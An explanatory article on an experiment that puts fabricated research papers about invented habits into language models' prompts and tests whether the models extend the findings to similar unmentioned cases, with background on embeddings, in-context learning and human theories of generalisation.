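# Do language models extend fabricated research in their prompt to similar cases it never mentioned?

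## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its answers depend on its training and on any text supplied with the question, such as instructions, earlier messages or documents a user has pasted in. In a small line of research, experimenters write fake research papers, place them before a question and check which of the model's answers change.

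Suppose a language model's prompt includes fake papers reporting that people who listen to unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with their lives than other people. The model then has to predict the life satisfaction of somebody who hears messages from mythical beings, which none of the papers mention. If the papers still raise its prediction, the model has extended an invented finding to a case that only resembles the one in the papers. Do language models do this, and if so, is it a fault?

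The example comes from an experiment in *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote four rows of seven statements about imaginary habits, all listed in the study's preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025). One row starts with "Listen to unicorn voices daily", followed by "Hear messages from mythical beings", and ends with "Have a dinosaur companion". The fake papers link the first statement to higher life satisfaction and the last to lower. These two are the *endpoint statements*. The papers leave out the five *intermediate statements*, which lie between the endpoints in meaning. If the papers change only the model's predictions for the endpoints, the effect is *localised*. If they also change its predictions for the intermediate statements, according to which endpoint each one resembles,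 the effect is *semantic generalisation*.

### Context and weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers inside it that are set during training and stay fixed while it answers. Most current models have billions of them. The *context* is the text the model receives when it answers. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares the context to a "working memory" and contrasts it with the training data. Companies measure the context's maximum size in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word. The limit for the leading Claude models is a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, so a handful of fake papers takes up very little of it. The study calls putting fake papers in the context *injection*.

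Text in the prompt can greatly change a language model's answers without changing its weights. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) used made-up facts that no model could have met in training, such as the existence of a metal, Zorvathine, that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Without the facts in its prompt, Qwen3, a small open model, got 4% of the questions about them right. With the relevant fact in the prompt, it got 91%. The marking was lenient: an answer that stated the fact got credit even if the question required something more. The weights were the same in both runs, so the improvement lasts only while the fact is in the prompt.

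Fake papers also don't carry over from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's documentation describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", so the model receives earlier messages only if the developer sends them again. Chat applications resend them automatically within a conversation, which is why it feels continuous. People who build AI agents often complain about this lack of memory. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that an agent that works out a difficult request today "starts from zero" when the same request comes back tomorrow.

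Memory features are a partial exception. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT compiles notes from a user's past chats in the background and supplies them to later ones, so something from a pasted paper could in principle reappear weeks later. But it would reappear as text in the context, and the model's weights would be unchanged.

In the central study, Pataranutaporn and colleagues call a statement "trained" if the fake papers mention it and "untrained" if they don't, although no training took place. They write of predictions that shift "only where trained", and in the preprint they call the intermediate statements "untrained transitions".

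### In-context learning

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to learn from its context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term narrowly, for learning from examples in the prompt. For instance, a model given several labeled film reviews and then an unlabeled one will usually supply a fitting label. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any adaptation to information in the prompt while the weights stay the same. The fake papers fit the broader sense because they contain claims about groups of people but no solved examples of the prediction task.

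Dherin and colleagues also give a reason why "training" is a tempting word for this. They proved that a context has the same effect on the output as a certain small edit to the weights would have. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of stacked blocks. In each block an attention layer gathers information from the context, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, W. Write *a* for the attention layer's output when the model gets the question alone, and *b* for its output when the papers come first. With the papers present, the next layer computes W*b*. The question alone would lead to exactly the same result if somebody replaced W with W + ΔW, where

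ΔW = W(*b* − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

To check this, multiply ΔW by *a*. Since *a*ᵀ*a* equals ‖*a*‖², what remains is W(*b* − *a*), precisely the part that was missing. (This is the simplest version, for one block. The full theorem covers a whole stack.)

Neither a person nor the computer running the model actually makes this edit. The edit also depends on *a*, and therefore on the question, so the papers don't produce a single altered model that answers every question. The algebra holds for any context, so it doesn't show how far the model will extend a finding from the cases in the papers to other cases.

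### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To claim that one statement lies between two others in meaning, an experimenter needs a measure of closeness. The usual one starts from *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes for a piece of text, and training pushes texts with similar meanings towards vectors that point in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

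cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The bottom is the product of the two lengths.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If "Listen to unicorn voices daily" has the vector (3, 4) and "Hear messages from mythical beings" has (4, 3), their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so their similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. If "Drive a laughing car", from another of the study's rows, has the vector (−4, 3), its dot product with the unicorn vector is −12 + 12 = 0, so their similarity is 0. The length of a vector doesn't affect similarity, because doubling the unicorn vector to (6, 8) doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction. When the similarity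 of two texts is high, the *semantic distance* between them is small.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues computed their similarities with text-embedding-3-large, an embedding model from OpenAI. They tested four other models: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B. The ordering of the statements therefore doesn't come from the tested models, and two statements that are close together in OpenAI's embedding may be further apart in, say, Claude's internal workings. Statements that are close together can also differ in meaning. The researchers give the example of "happiness" and "life satisfaction", which overlap heavily in ordinary language but which psychologists treat as different things.

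### Predicting a survey answer

Some social scientists use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. The model is given a profile of a person and predicts how that person would answer a survey question. The profiles in the central study came from the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, and list things like gender, age, education, employment, health and country. The model is then asked "how satisfied is this person with their life nowadays", on a scale from 0 (not satisfied at all) to 10 (completely satisfied), although the survey itself uses a scale from 1 to 10. The model never gets the person's real answer. For the fake-papers experiment, the researchers added one clause to the profile, such as "and has a dinosaur companion".

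The models did passably on ordinary profiles, missing the real answers by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a standard statistical regression, which, unlike the models, was fitted to real answers. Newer models show some of the same patterns. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, had six of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, predict life satisfaction from the profiles of 93,901 respondents. Each step up a ten-step income ladder went with 0.22 more points of life satisfaction in the real answers and 0.24 to 0.28 more in the predictions. But the models understated the spread of answers within an income group by 24% to 60%.

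No survey of unicorn voices exists, so a prediction about them can't be checked for accuracy. The experiment measures the prediction with the fake papers in the context minus the prediction without them.

The fake papers state their findings in *standard deviations*. A standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average (the square root of the mean squared distance), and researchers use it to compare effects across different scales. The papers give each endpoint statement an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, upwards for one and downwards for the other. The size of that effect in points depends on which set of scores is used to calculate the standard deviation. The real survey answers averaged 7.0 with a standard deviation of 2.28, which makes the effect about 0.68 points. That is larger than the effect of a major life event such as marriage or unemployment, which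 Pataranutaporn and colleagues put at around 0.4 points. But the models' own predictions for the survey profiles vary less, with standard deviations from 1.07 to 1.36, which makes the effect only 0.32 to 0.41 points. A model that applied the papers exactly could defensibly use either calculation.

### Three meanings of "absorb"

It is natural to ask whether a model has "absorbed" the fake papers, but the word runs together three questions that need different evidence.

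The easiest question to test is whether the fabricated papers change the model's answer. We can compare its predictions for somebody who listens to unicorn voices with and without the papers in the prompt. A difference shows that the context had an effect, though some of that effect might come from academic-sounding text in general rather than from the papers' finding.

Testing whether the change reaches cases the papers never mention takes separate questions, and it matters how those cases relate to the original claim. O'Neill and colleagues asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The fact about the metal doesn't mention vessels or nitrogen, but it implies that the vessel would melt, because liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C. By contrast, someone could accept every word of the unicorn papers and still believe, without contradiction, that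 messages from mythical beings help no one. Such messages only resemble what the papers describe, and it is debatable whether resemblance is a good enough reason to change a prediction.

A satisfaction score can't show whether the model treats a claim as true. A student can correctly solve an exercise about a planet with half the Earth's gravity without believing the premise. Most of O'Neill and colleagues' invented facts contradict what is generally known about the world, and Qwen3 still answered in line with them when they were in the prompt. Those answers are good evidence that the model used the facts, but poor evidence that it would say they were true if somebody asked whether an invented metal exists.

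The answers to these questions can vary independently. One model might accept the unicorn finding as established but decline to extend it to mythical beings in general, as a cautious scientist would. Another might treat the papers as fiction and extend the finding freely, reasoning that if unicorn voices make people happy in that fictional world, messages from mythical beings probably do too. The second model would show more semantic generalisation even though only the first believed the fabricated finding.

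## How was the fabricated-papers experiment run, and what did it find?

The fake papers are a small part of a study of whether language models can stand in for survey respondents. Pataranutaporn and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in July 2025 and published a revised version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that November. Most of the study compares four models' predictions with the real answers of 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. The researchers added the fake papers to try to explain a pattern in the models' mistakes.

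The models usually got the direction of an influence right. For example, they predicted lower satisfaction for people who were unemployed or in poor health, as the survey found. But Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that the sizes were often wrong. The models exaggerated the harm from unemployment and poor health, and they gave too much weight to education and to how important a person thinks democracy is. They gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people feel they have. They also understated the differences between countries. After adjustment for people's circumstances, actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it. The predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level.

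The researchers suggest two causes. One is that models learn mainly from text written in rich countries where most people are online. Consistent with this, the errors were larger in poorer and less connected countries. The other is what they call *semantic overgeneralization*, in which a model transfers an association from one thing to another because the words for them are close. People often write about education as a mark of success, so a model that relies on such associations will overestimate how satisfied educated people are.

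This second explanation is hard to test on education itself, because a model's training data contain a vast amount of writing about education that nobody can easily remove to see what changes. The researchers instead invented habits, so they could be fairly sure that the only evidence linking a habit to life satisfaction was what they had put in the prompt.

### Four rows of invented habits

The study calls each row of seven statements a *scenario*. This is the unicorn scenario in full, with the effect on life satisfaction that each version of the fake papers reports, in standard deviations (SD):

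| No. | Statement | Original papers | Reversed papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listen to unicorn voices daily | +0.3 SD | −0.3 SD |
| 2 | Hear messages from mythical beings | no claim | no claim |
| 3 | Detect whispers from fairy friends | no claim | no claim |
| 4 | Sense the secrets of legendary beings | no claim | no claim |
| 5 | Befriend creatures that speak riddles | no claim | no claim |
| 6 | Keep an ancient dragon as a pet | no claim | no claim |
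| 7 | Have a dinosaur companion | −0.3 SD | +0.3 SD |

Pataranutaporn and colleagues list three other scenarios in the preprint, all just as whimsical. One runs from "Use origami birds as messengers" to "Speak with household objects", another from "Wear only clothes made of moondust" to "Often eat food that changes color", and the last from "Drive a laughing car" to "Adopt a family of singing mushrooms". The researchers chose arbitrarily which endpoint would be the beneficial one.

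The researchers arranged each row by the cosine similarity of the statements' embeddings. The numbers from 1 to 7 give only the order, and neighboring statements aren't all equally far apart. In the moondust scenario, the first three statements are about clothes and the last four about food and drink, with an obvious break after "Wear garments that shift with emotions". The unicorn scenario has a smaller break, where the statements move from hearing and sensing magical creatures to living with them.

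### What the models received

OpenAI's o3, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, wrote several fake papers for each scenario. The papers imitate the structure and tone of peer-reviewed articles.

The experiment has four groups of runs, or *arms*, which differ in what the model reads before the question. In the *control arm*, it reads no fake papers. In the *placebo arm*, it reads three fake papers about other invented habits that no question mentions. In the *original arm*, it reads those three papers and the ones about the endpoint statements. The *reversed arm* is the same as the original arm, except that every finding about the endpoints is reversed, so unicorn voices go with lower satisfaction and dinosaur companions with higher.

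The original arm includes the three placebo papers because academic text on any subject might change a model's predictions, perhaps by making the model more cautious with high scores. Any such change should appear in the placebo arm too, so subtracting one arm from the other removes it. The match isn't perfect, because the original arm still has more text.

The respondent's profile, with its added clause, follows the papers. A profile lists up to 46 characteristics, so the invented habit is one detail among dozens. Most of the others, such as health and income, do matter to real people's satisfaction.

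The researchers describe the experiment as randomized, and it has an advantage over most randomized trials with people because it used the same set of prompts in every arm. A medical trial has to compare different patients, since one patient can't both take a drug and not take it. In this experiment, the person with the dinosaur is the same 30-year-old Brazilian woman with and without the papers. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so her score in one arm can't influence her score in another.

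The number of prompts is less clear. According to the methods sections of both versions, each statement in each scenario had 300 profiles, which makes 4 × 7 × 300 = 8,400 prompts per model. But in the preprint's results, Pataranutaporn and colleagues report 400 prompts per statement, or 2,800 per model "for each intervention". The journal version omits the 400 and gives 2,800 per model. Since 8,400 is three times 2,800, the smaller number may cover only one part of the experiment, but the researchers don't explain the difference.

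### From predictions to effects

The quantity of interest is how much the fake papers change the prediction for each of the seven statements. The researchers estimate it with a regression, which in this case does little more than compare averages:

LS = α + β₁ · Treatment + β₂ · Condition + β₃ · (Treatment × Condition) + γ + ε

LS is the predicted life satisfaction. *Treatment* is 1 if the model had the papers about the endpoints and 0 if it didn't. *Condition* is the statement's number. The regression treats these numbers as labels rather than amounts, so it doesn't assume that the steps between statements are equal, and β₂ and β₃ are each a set of coefficients, one for every statement except the baseline. The γ term removes average differences between the four scenarios, and ε is the residual.

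A made-up example shows what the coefficients do. Without the papers, a model predicts an average of 6.8 for people who listen to unicorn voices and 6.6 for people with a dinosaur companion. With the papers, it predicts 7.2 and 6.2. Unicorn voices are the baseline.

- β₁ is the papers' effect on the baseline statement, 7.2 − 6.8 = 0.4.
- β₂ for the dinosaur is the difference that existed without the papers, 6.6 − 6.8 = −0.2.
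- β₃ for the dinosaur is the papers' effect there, 6.2 − 6.6 = −0.4, minus their effect on the baseline. That makes −0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that β₃ captures the difference between the arms for each statement. But with this standard coding, the difference for the dinosaur statement is β₁ + β₃, or 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Their graphs presumably show that sum, since they include a value for all seven statements.

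The β₂ coefficients matter because a model's predictions may differ between statements even without the fake papers. For example, many people do what the sixth statement in the origami scenario describes, "Speak to house plants", and a model may well have learned some idea of how satisfied they are. That idea affects the prediction both with and without the fake papers, so it cancels out when the two predictions are compared.

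Each profile produces several predictions, which tend to be high or low together, so the researchers clustered the standard errors by individual. This keeps the regression from treating the predictions as independent evidence. The researchers also *preregistered* the experiment by filing a plan with AsPredicted, a website for that purpose, before analyzing the data. Preregistration makes it harder to choose a hypothesis or analysis to suit the results.

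### The two hypotheses

The null hypothesis is that the effect is limited to statements 1 and 7, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues call "proper localisation" in the preprint. The alternative is that it generalises semantically to statements 2 to 6, which they describe in the journal version as extrapolation from "surface similarity". They therefore judge a model to do well if it ignores the resemblance between statements, which is a debatable standard.

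For GPT-4o mini, for example, the papers' effect is about 0.38 points, measured by the spread of the model's own predictions. The table shows the changes we would expect on that scale under the hypotheses. In the last column, I assume for simplicity that the effect declines in equal steps, which the researchers did not predict.

| Statement | Localised effect | Even spread along the row |
|---|---|---|
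| 1 | +0.38 | +0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 7 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

These are averages over many profiles. A model that answers in whole numbers can produce an average rise of 0.38 by raising 38 scores out of 100 by one point and leaving the others unchanged.

### The results

Three of the four models extended the findings to statements the papers never mention. In GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, the papers' effect on predicted satisfaction changed smoothly from the first statement to the last. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions shifted in the same direction, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance.

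| Model | 0.3 SD of its own predictions | Effect along the seven statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.38 points | steep, consistent gradient |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.36 points | steep, consistent gradient |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 points | shallower and more erratic gradient |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.41 points | slight gradient, no significant difference from control at any statement |

Differences in how the models use the satisfaction scale may explain a small part of Llama's result, but they don't explain Claude's. Llama's predictions vary the least, so if it applied the papers as faithfully as GPT-4o mini but on its own scale, its gradient would still be about a sixth shallower than GPT-4o mini's. Claude's predictions vary the most, so by this explanation its gradient should have been the steepest of the four.

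OpenAI supplied the model that wrote the fake papers, the measure of similarity and one of the tested models, GPT-4o mini. The gradient was just as clear in Google's Gemma, so it probably doesn't depend on the tested model being related to the one that wrote the papers.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues graph the effects with shaded 95% confidence intervals, but in the article's text they describe them with words like "sharp" and "shallower" and give no numbers. Readers therefore can't tell from the text, for example, whether the fabricated papers shifted GPT-4o mini's predictions for messages from mythical beings almost as much as its predictions for unicorn voices, or only half as much. The predictions and analysis code are public, so other researchers can calculate this.

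### Claude's weak response

In the preprint, Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions didn't differ significantly from the control arm at any single statement, including statements 1 and 7, the ones the papers are about. Claude didn't clearly extend the papers to new cases, but it didn't show a localised effect either, since that requires a clear change at statements 1 and 7 and none in between. None of the four models produced that pattern, which the null hypothesis describes.

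The sample was probably large enough to reveal a full response. Claude's ordinary predictions have a standard deviation of 1.36 points. If there were 400 predictions per statement in each arm, the margin of error for the difference between two arms would be roughly

1.96 × 1.36 × √(2/400) ≈ 0.19 points.

With 1,200 predictions (300 profiles in each of four scenarios), it would be about 0.11. A model that applied the papers' finding on Claude's scale would have moved by 0.41 points. So Claude most likely gave the finding much less than full weight, even when the question was about exactly the habit the papers described. This result is weak evidence of how far Claude would extend a finding it did use.

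### Reversal and placebo

When the researchers reversed the direction of the findings, the gradient also reversed. Statements near the unicorn end got lower predictions than in the control arm, and statements near the dinosaur end got higher ones.

Because the gradient followed the direction of the findings, the models must have used what the papers reported about each habit. The original arm alone couldn't show this, because the models might already have associated unicorns with happiness more than they did dinosaurs, and reading about both might have made them exaggerate the difference. If so, the reversed papers, which bring up the same habits, would have produced the same gradient as the original ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report the reversal for all four models, but the evidence from Claude is limited because its original gradient was so weak.

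The placebo papers, which were academic-sounding text about unrelated inventions, produced no gradient between the two ends of a row, so the effect depends on what the papers are about. The researchers also compared the original and reversed arms with the placebo arm, which is the stricter comparison because both sides include the three unrelated papers.

Together, the two checks are good evidence that the fabricated findings caused the change in GPT-4o mini and Gemma. The evidence is somewhat weaker for Llama, whose results were noisier.

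### The age of the models

All four models are several generations old. GPT-4o mini came out in July 2024, and the newest, Gemma 3, in March 2025. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were also the small, cheap models in their families, though the researchers call the models "state-of-the-art".

This is common in academic work. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 18,574 papers that evaluate AI models, found that since mid-2023 the models evaluated have scored lower on a capability index than the best model available at the time.

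No one appears to have published a repeat of the fabricated-papers experiment on newer models. The closest study is by Powdthavee, one of the original researchers, who tested newer models with the same survey but no fake papers. One of his tests resembles the earlier design because it changes a single detail in a profile and keeps everything else the same. He had Claude Sonnet 5 predict the satisfaction of 2,000 respondents at each of ten income levels. The prediction rose by 0.154 points per level (95% confidence interval 0.148 to 0.161), or about 1.4 points from the bottom to the top. So a recent Claude model responds to one changed line in a long profile, at least when the line is about something as familiar as income.

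*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 lists of papers and asked about research questions that the papers leave open. Astra treated the question as open in 82% of its answers when the list contained only papers on the same topic, but in only 30% when the list included the paper that the question came from. The rest of its answers hedged. For Sonnet, the share fell from 50% to 38%. A paper can evidently make a current model less willing to call a question open even though the paper doesn't answer it. But these papers were real, and the source paper is much more closely related to its question than a unicorn study is to a pet dragon.

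Another test in the same work comes closer to testing for a gradient. The researchers put scientific terms into a fixed question template and classed the resulting questions as nonsensical, far-fetched or plausible by how often the terms appear together in published papers. Nobody had studied any of these questions, but 1% of answers to the nonsensical ones, 7% of answers to the far-fetched ones and 19% of answers to the plausible ones implied that somebody had.

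None of this shows how a current model would respond to the unicorn papers. It might react more strongly than GPT-4o mini did if it follows its prompt more closely, or it might ignore the papers if it is better at spotting invented studies.

### The researchers' interpretation

Pataranutaporn and colleagues regard the gradients as "direct evidence" that language models "extrapolate along semantic associations rather than abstract reasoning". They think models often "treat linguistic similarity as if it implied conceptual equivalence". On this account, a model raises its prediction for people who hear messages from mythical beings because the phrase is close to "unicorn voices", without checking whether the evidence covers both. In the abstract on the MIT Media Lab website, they write more bluntly that the models rely on "surface-level linguistic associations rather than conceptual understanding".

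They write that this can be an efficient strategy in familiar areas. They worry about unfamiliar ones and about policy, where two things can sound alike but affect people's lives differently.

The researchers also see a trade-off between models. GPT-4o mini and Gemma respond readily to new information but are more likely to apply it too broadly, while Claude responds less and keeps "tighter semantic boundaries". The description of GPT-4o mini and Gemma fits the results, if we accept that applying the information so broadly is a fault. But the results don't show that Claude has a boundary, because its answers changed little anywhere. Evidence of a boundary would be answers that changed on one side of it but not the other. The researchers nonetheless chose Claude for their next experiment, on correcting a real error about sub-Saharan Africa, because they expected it to limit unwanted effects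 on other countries.

The most ambitious part of the interpretation applies the results to real people. The researchers call the gradients "consistent with" the models' overestimates of education and democracy and their underestimates of income and freedom. This claim is fair but weak. The models had the unicorn papers in their prompt but no papers about education, so whatever leads them to overrate education is in their weights. Models may stretch a finding in the prompt for the same reason that they pick up overly broad associations in training, but the experiment only measures how they treat findings in the prompt.

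If they did have the same source, we might expect the models that extended the fake papers' findings most to make the biggest mistakes about real people. The study's limited evidence on this is mixed. In the preprint, Pataranutaporn and colleagues name Claude, which barely reacted to the papers, as the one model that didn't predict a strong effect of education, which fits the theory. The journal version no longer mentions this exception. Overall accuracy doesn't fit the theory, because GPT-4o mini and Gemma had the steepest gradients, but GPT-4o mini tied with Llama for the smallest average error of the four models, while Gemma had the largest. Four models are too few for either comparison to settle much.

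At least one of the errors may also be smaller in newer models. The 2025 models gave income too little weight, while the six newer models Powdthavee tested predicted slightly larger differences between income groups than the survey shows. The two results aren't directly comparable, because only the earlier one adjusts for people's other characteristics. Still, it would be risky to assume that current models make the same mistakes about real people, let alone for the same reason.

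The researchers acknowledge that their prompts were "stylized" and "synthetic", and they call for tests with real policy information. A more basic problem is that, in contrasting linguistic association with conceptual understanding, they assume a system with real understanding would not have changed its predictions for the five intermediate statements.

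## Is it a mistake to extend a finding to similar cases?

Extending a finding to similar cases may be a mistake here because the habits are invented. A model's only evidence about them is the fake papers, which cover just two habits in each row. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue in their preprint that a model reasoning "from first principles" therefore has no basis for changing its predictions about the other five and "should be indifferent" to them.

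The researchers' real-world examples explain why they distrust resemblance. Education is only weakly associated with life satisfaction among people with similar incomes, health and marital status, even though writers often link it to success. The researchers think the models exaggerated the harm from unemployment because its psychological effects are prominent in Western writing. Surveys that asked real people about their lives showed that the models were wrong about both education and unemployment.

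Nobody can check a prediction about messages from mythical beings that way. Also, if a habit being fictional were a reason to leave a prediction unchanged, it would be a reason to ignore what the papers report about unicorn voices too. Yet under the null hypothesis, a full response at the two endpoints is proper. It describes a reader who fully believes the papers about unicorn voices but learns nothing from them about any other magical creature.

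Such a reader would have to be oddly confident. The model gives a single number, which has to combine how likely an effect is with how large it would be. Suppose somebody trusts the unicorn papers and thinks there is a 40% chance that messages from mythical beings have the same effect, a rise of 0.3 standard deviations, and a 60% chance that they have none. Their best prediction is a rise of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 standard deviations. They would predict no change only if they put the chance of an effect at zero, or if they expected possible benefits and harms to cancel out exactly. Zero seems too low, at least because the mythical beings may include unicorns.

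"Surface" similarity is also an odd description of what connects these statements, because the connection goes deeper than wording. "Listen to unicorn voices daily" and "Hear messages from mythical beings" share no words. To find them similar, a model needs to have learned that unicorns are mythical beings and that voices can carry messages, though this may fall short of understanding.

### Similarity in human reasoning

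People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones readily conclude that sparrows have them too, but are much less sure about whales. Psychologists call this *category-based induction*. Heit's (2000) review of decades of these experiments, *Properties of Inductive Reasoning*, lists the effect of similarity first among the field's "touchstone results". The next is typicality, meaning that people generalise more from a typical member of a category than from an unusual one. If the same holds for magical creatures, a finding about unicorns should generalise further than one about dinosaurs, which aren't mythical.

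The best-known account of these judgments is the *similarity-coverage model*, from Osherson, Smith and colleagues (1990), in *Category-based induction*. It scores how strongly a known fact supports a new conclusion:

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

Similarity is how much the known case resembles the new one. Coverage is how well the known case represents the smallest category that contains both. For robins and sparrows that category is birds, and robins resemble most birds fairly well. For robins and whales it is animals, which robins represent poorly. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from person to person. With α at 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.7, the conclusion about sparrows gets a strength of 0.8. With a similarity of 0.1 and a coverage of 0.3, the one about whales gets 0.2. (These inputs are made up.)

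Coverage explains why varied evidence is more persuasive than repetitive evidence. A property seems more plausible for mammals in general if cows and mice have it than if cows and buffalo do, because buffalo add little coverage beyond cows. Osherson and colleagues report that the model accounts for 13 such patterns and for the numerical results of several experiments.

By this account, a reader of the unicorn papers should raise their prediction more for messages from mythical beings than for keeping a dragon, because only a much broader category contains both unicorn voices and pet dragons. The theory fits this case imperfectly, since it was built for properties that an animal either has or lacks, such as a type of bone, and the fake papers report effects of a certain size, one of them negative.

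### Shepard's law

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that generalisation follows the same curve in all kinds of tasks and species. If an animal or person learns that something has a consequence, such as food, their tendency to expect that consequence from something else falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between the two:

*g*(*d*) = e^(−*kd*)

Here *d* is the distance, *k* sets how quickly the expectation fades, and *g* is 1 when the two things are identical. The distance is psychological rather than physical, so researchers infer it from how people or animals respond. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that bees generalised according to the law for both the distance and the direction of a landmark.

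Shepard also explained why a sensible learner would behave like this. Suppose a gardener knows that a seedling thrives at 20 °C and wonders about other temperatures. She assumes that it thrives across an unbroken range that includes 20 °C, but she doesn't know its limits. Suppose also that the range is equally likely to be 4 or 10 degrees wide, and equally likely to lie anywhere that includes 20 °C. Half of the possible 4-degree ranges also include 22 °C, and so do four fifths of the 10-degree ones, so the chance that the seedling thrives at 22 °C is 65%. The same calculation gives 30% at 24 °C, 20% at 26 °C and 10% at 28 °C, so the chance drops quickly at first and then more slowly.

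More possible widths make the curve smoother. For a range of width *s*, the chance that it also includes a point at distance *d* is 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is larger than *s*. If the gardener's probabilities for the width follow the density *k*²*s*e^(−*ks*), the average comes out as exactly Shepard's curve:

∫ (1 − *d*/*s*) *k*²*s*e^(−*ks*) d*s* = e^(−*kd*), with *s* running from *d* to infinity.

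The gardener can tell 22 °C from 20 °C. She extends her finding because she doesn't know where its limits are, and it would be foolish to assume they lie exactly at the temperature she tested. A language model could likewise distinguish unicorns from other mythical beings and still generalise from one to the other, so a gradient in its predictions is poor evidence for Pataranutaporn and colleagues' view that the model mistakes similar wording for the same concept.

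### How far should a finding spread?

Later theorists restated Shepard's explanation in terms of Bayesian probability, which makes it much more flexible. The learner lists hypotheses about which cases a finding covers, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities on the evidence. The probability that the finding covers a new case is the sum of the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it. A hypothesis can cover cases that aren't next to each other. Someone fined for parking on Monday the 6th should worry more about Monday the 13th than about Tuesday the 7th, although Tuesday is closer, because parking rules often depend on the day of the week.

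In this framework, extra evidence can narrow a generalisation. Suppose a reader starts with two equally likely hypotheses. On the narrow one, only unicorn voices raise life satisfaction. On the broad one, all four of the habits in the row that involve hearing or sensing magical creatures do. Suppose also that scientists pick the habits they study at random from those that work. A given paper is then certain to be about unicorn voices if the narrow hypothesis is true, but has only a one in four chance of being about them if the broad one is. More generally, after *n* papers that all fit a hypothesis covering *m* habits, the hypothesis's probability is proportional to its initial probability divided by *m*ⁿ. Cognitive scientists call this the *size principle*.

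The probability of the broad hypothesis falls from 50% to 20% after one unicorn paper and to 1.5% after three. If three other habits worked just as well, it would be a strange coincidence for all the papers to be about the same one. The expected effect of messages from mythical beings is therefore 0.015 × 0.3, or about 0.005 standard deviations, which is close to the flat prediction that Pataranutaporn and colleagues wanted.

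But real scientists often study a topic because others have studied it before. If the second and third papers are about unicorn voices only because the first one was, they provide no further evidence about whether other creatures have the same effect. The probability of the broad hypothesis then stays at 20%, as it was after the first paper, and the expected effect is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations, a fifth of the full effect. The experiment gives the model no indication of which assumption to make. I find the second more natural for a stack of research papers, but preferring the first is also reasonable.

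Which similarities matter also depends on the property. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, note that people expect bears and whales to share anatomical features, because both are mammals, but might expect tigers and eagles to share a way of hunting. For life satisfaction, the company a magical creature provides could matter, or how much work it is to look after. The embedding used to arrange the fake habits gives each pair of statements a single similarity score, whatever the property. A careful reader might therefore extend the findings based on quite different similarities from those used in the experiment.

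### Two learners and seven statements

A simple calculation shows what similarity-based learning predicts for the experiment. It places the seven statements at positions 0 to 6, gives the habit at one end an effect of +1 and the habit at the other end −1, and lets similarity fall with distance *d* as e^(−0.5*d*). The real statements aren't evenly spaced, and the rate of 0.5 is arbitrary.

One kind of learner takes an average of the two findings, weighted by how similar each is to the statement in question. For a statement at position *x*, that is

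(e^(−0.5*x*) − e^(−0.5(6 − *x*))) / (e^(−0.5*x*) + e^(−0.5(6 − *x*)))

Another kind uses only the top of the fraction, so its expectation returns to zero as a statement gets further from both findings.

| Statement | Averaging learner | Fading learner | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Listen to unicorn voices daily | +0.91 | +0.95 | +1 |
| 2. Hear messages from mythical beings | +0.76 | +0.52 | 0 |
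| 3. Detect whispers from fairy friends | +0.46 | +0.23 | 0 |
| 4. Sense the secrets of legendary beings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Befriend creatures that speak riddles | −0.46 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 6. Keep an ancient dragon as a pet | −0.76 | −0.52 | 0 |
| 7. Have a dinosaur companion | −0.91 | −0.95 | −1 |

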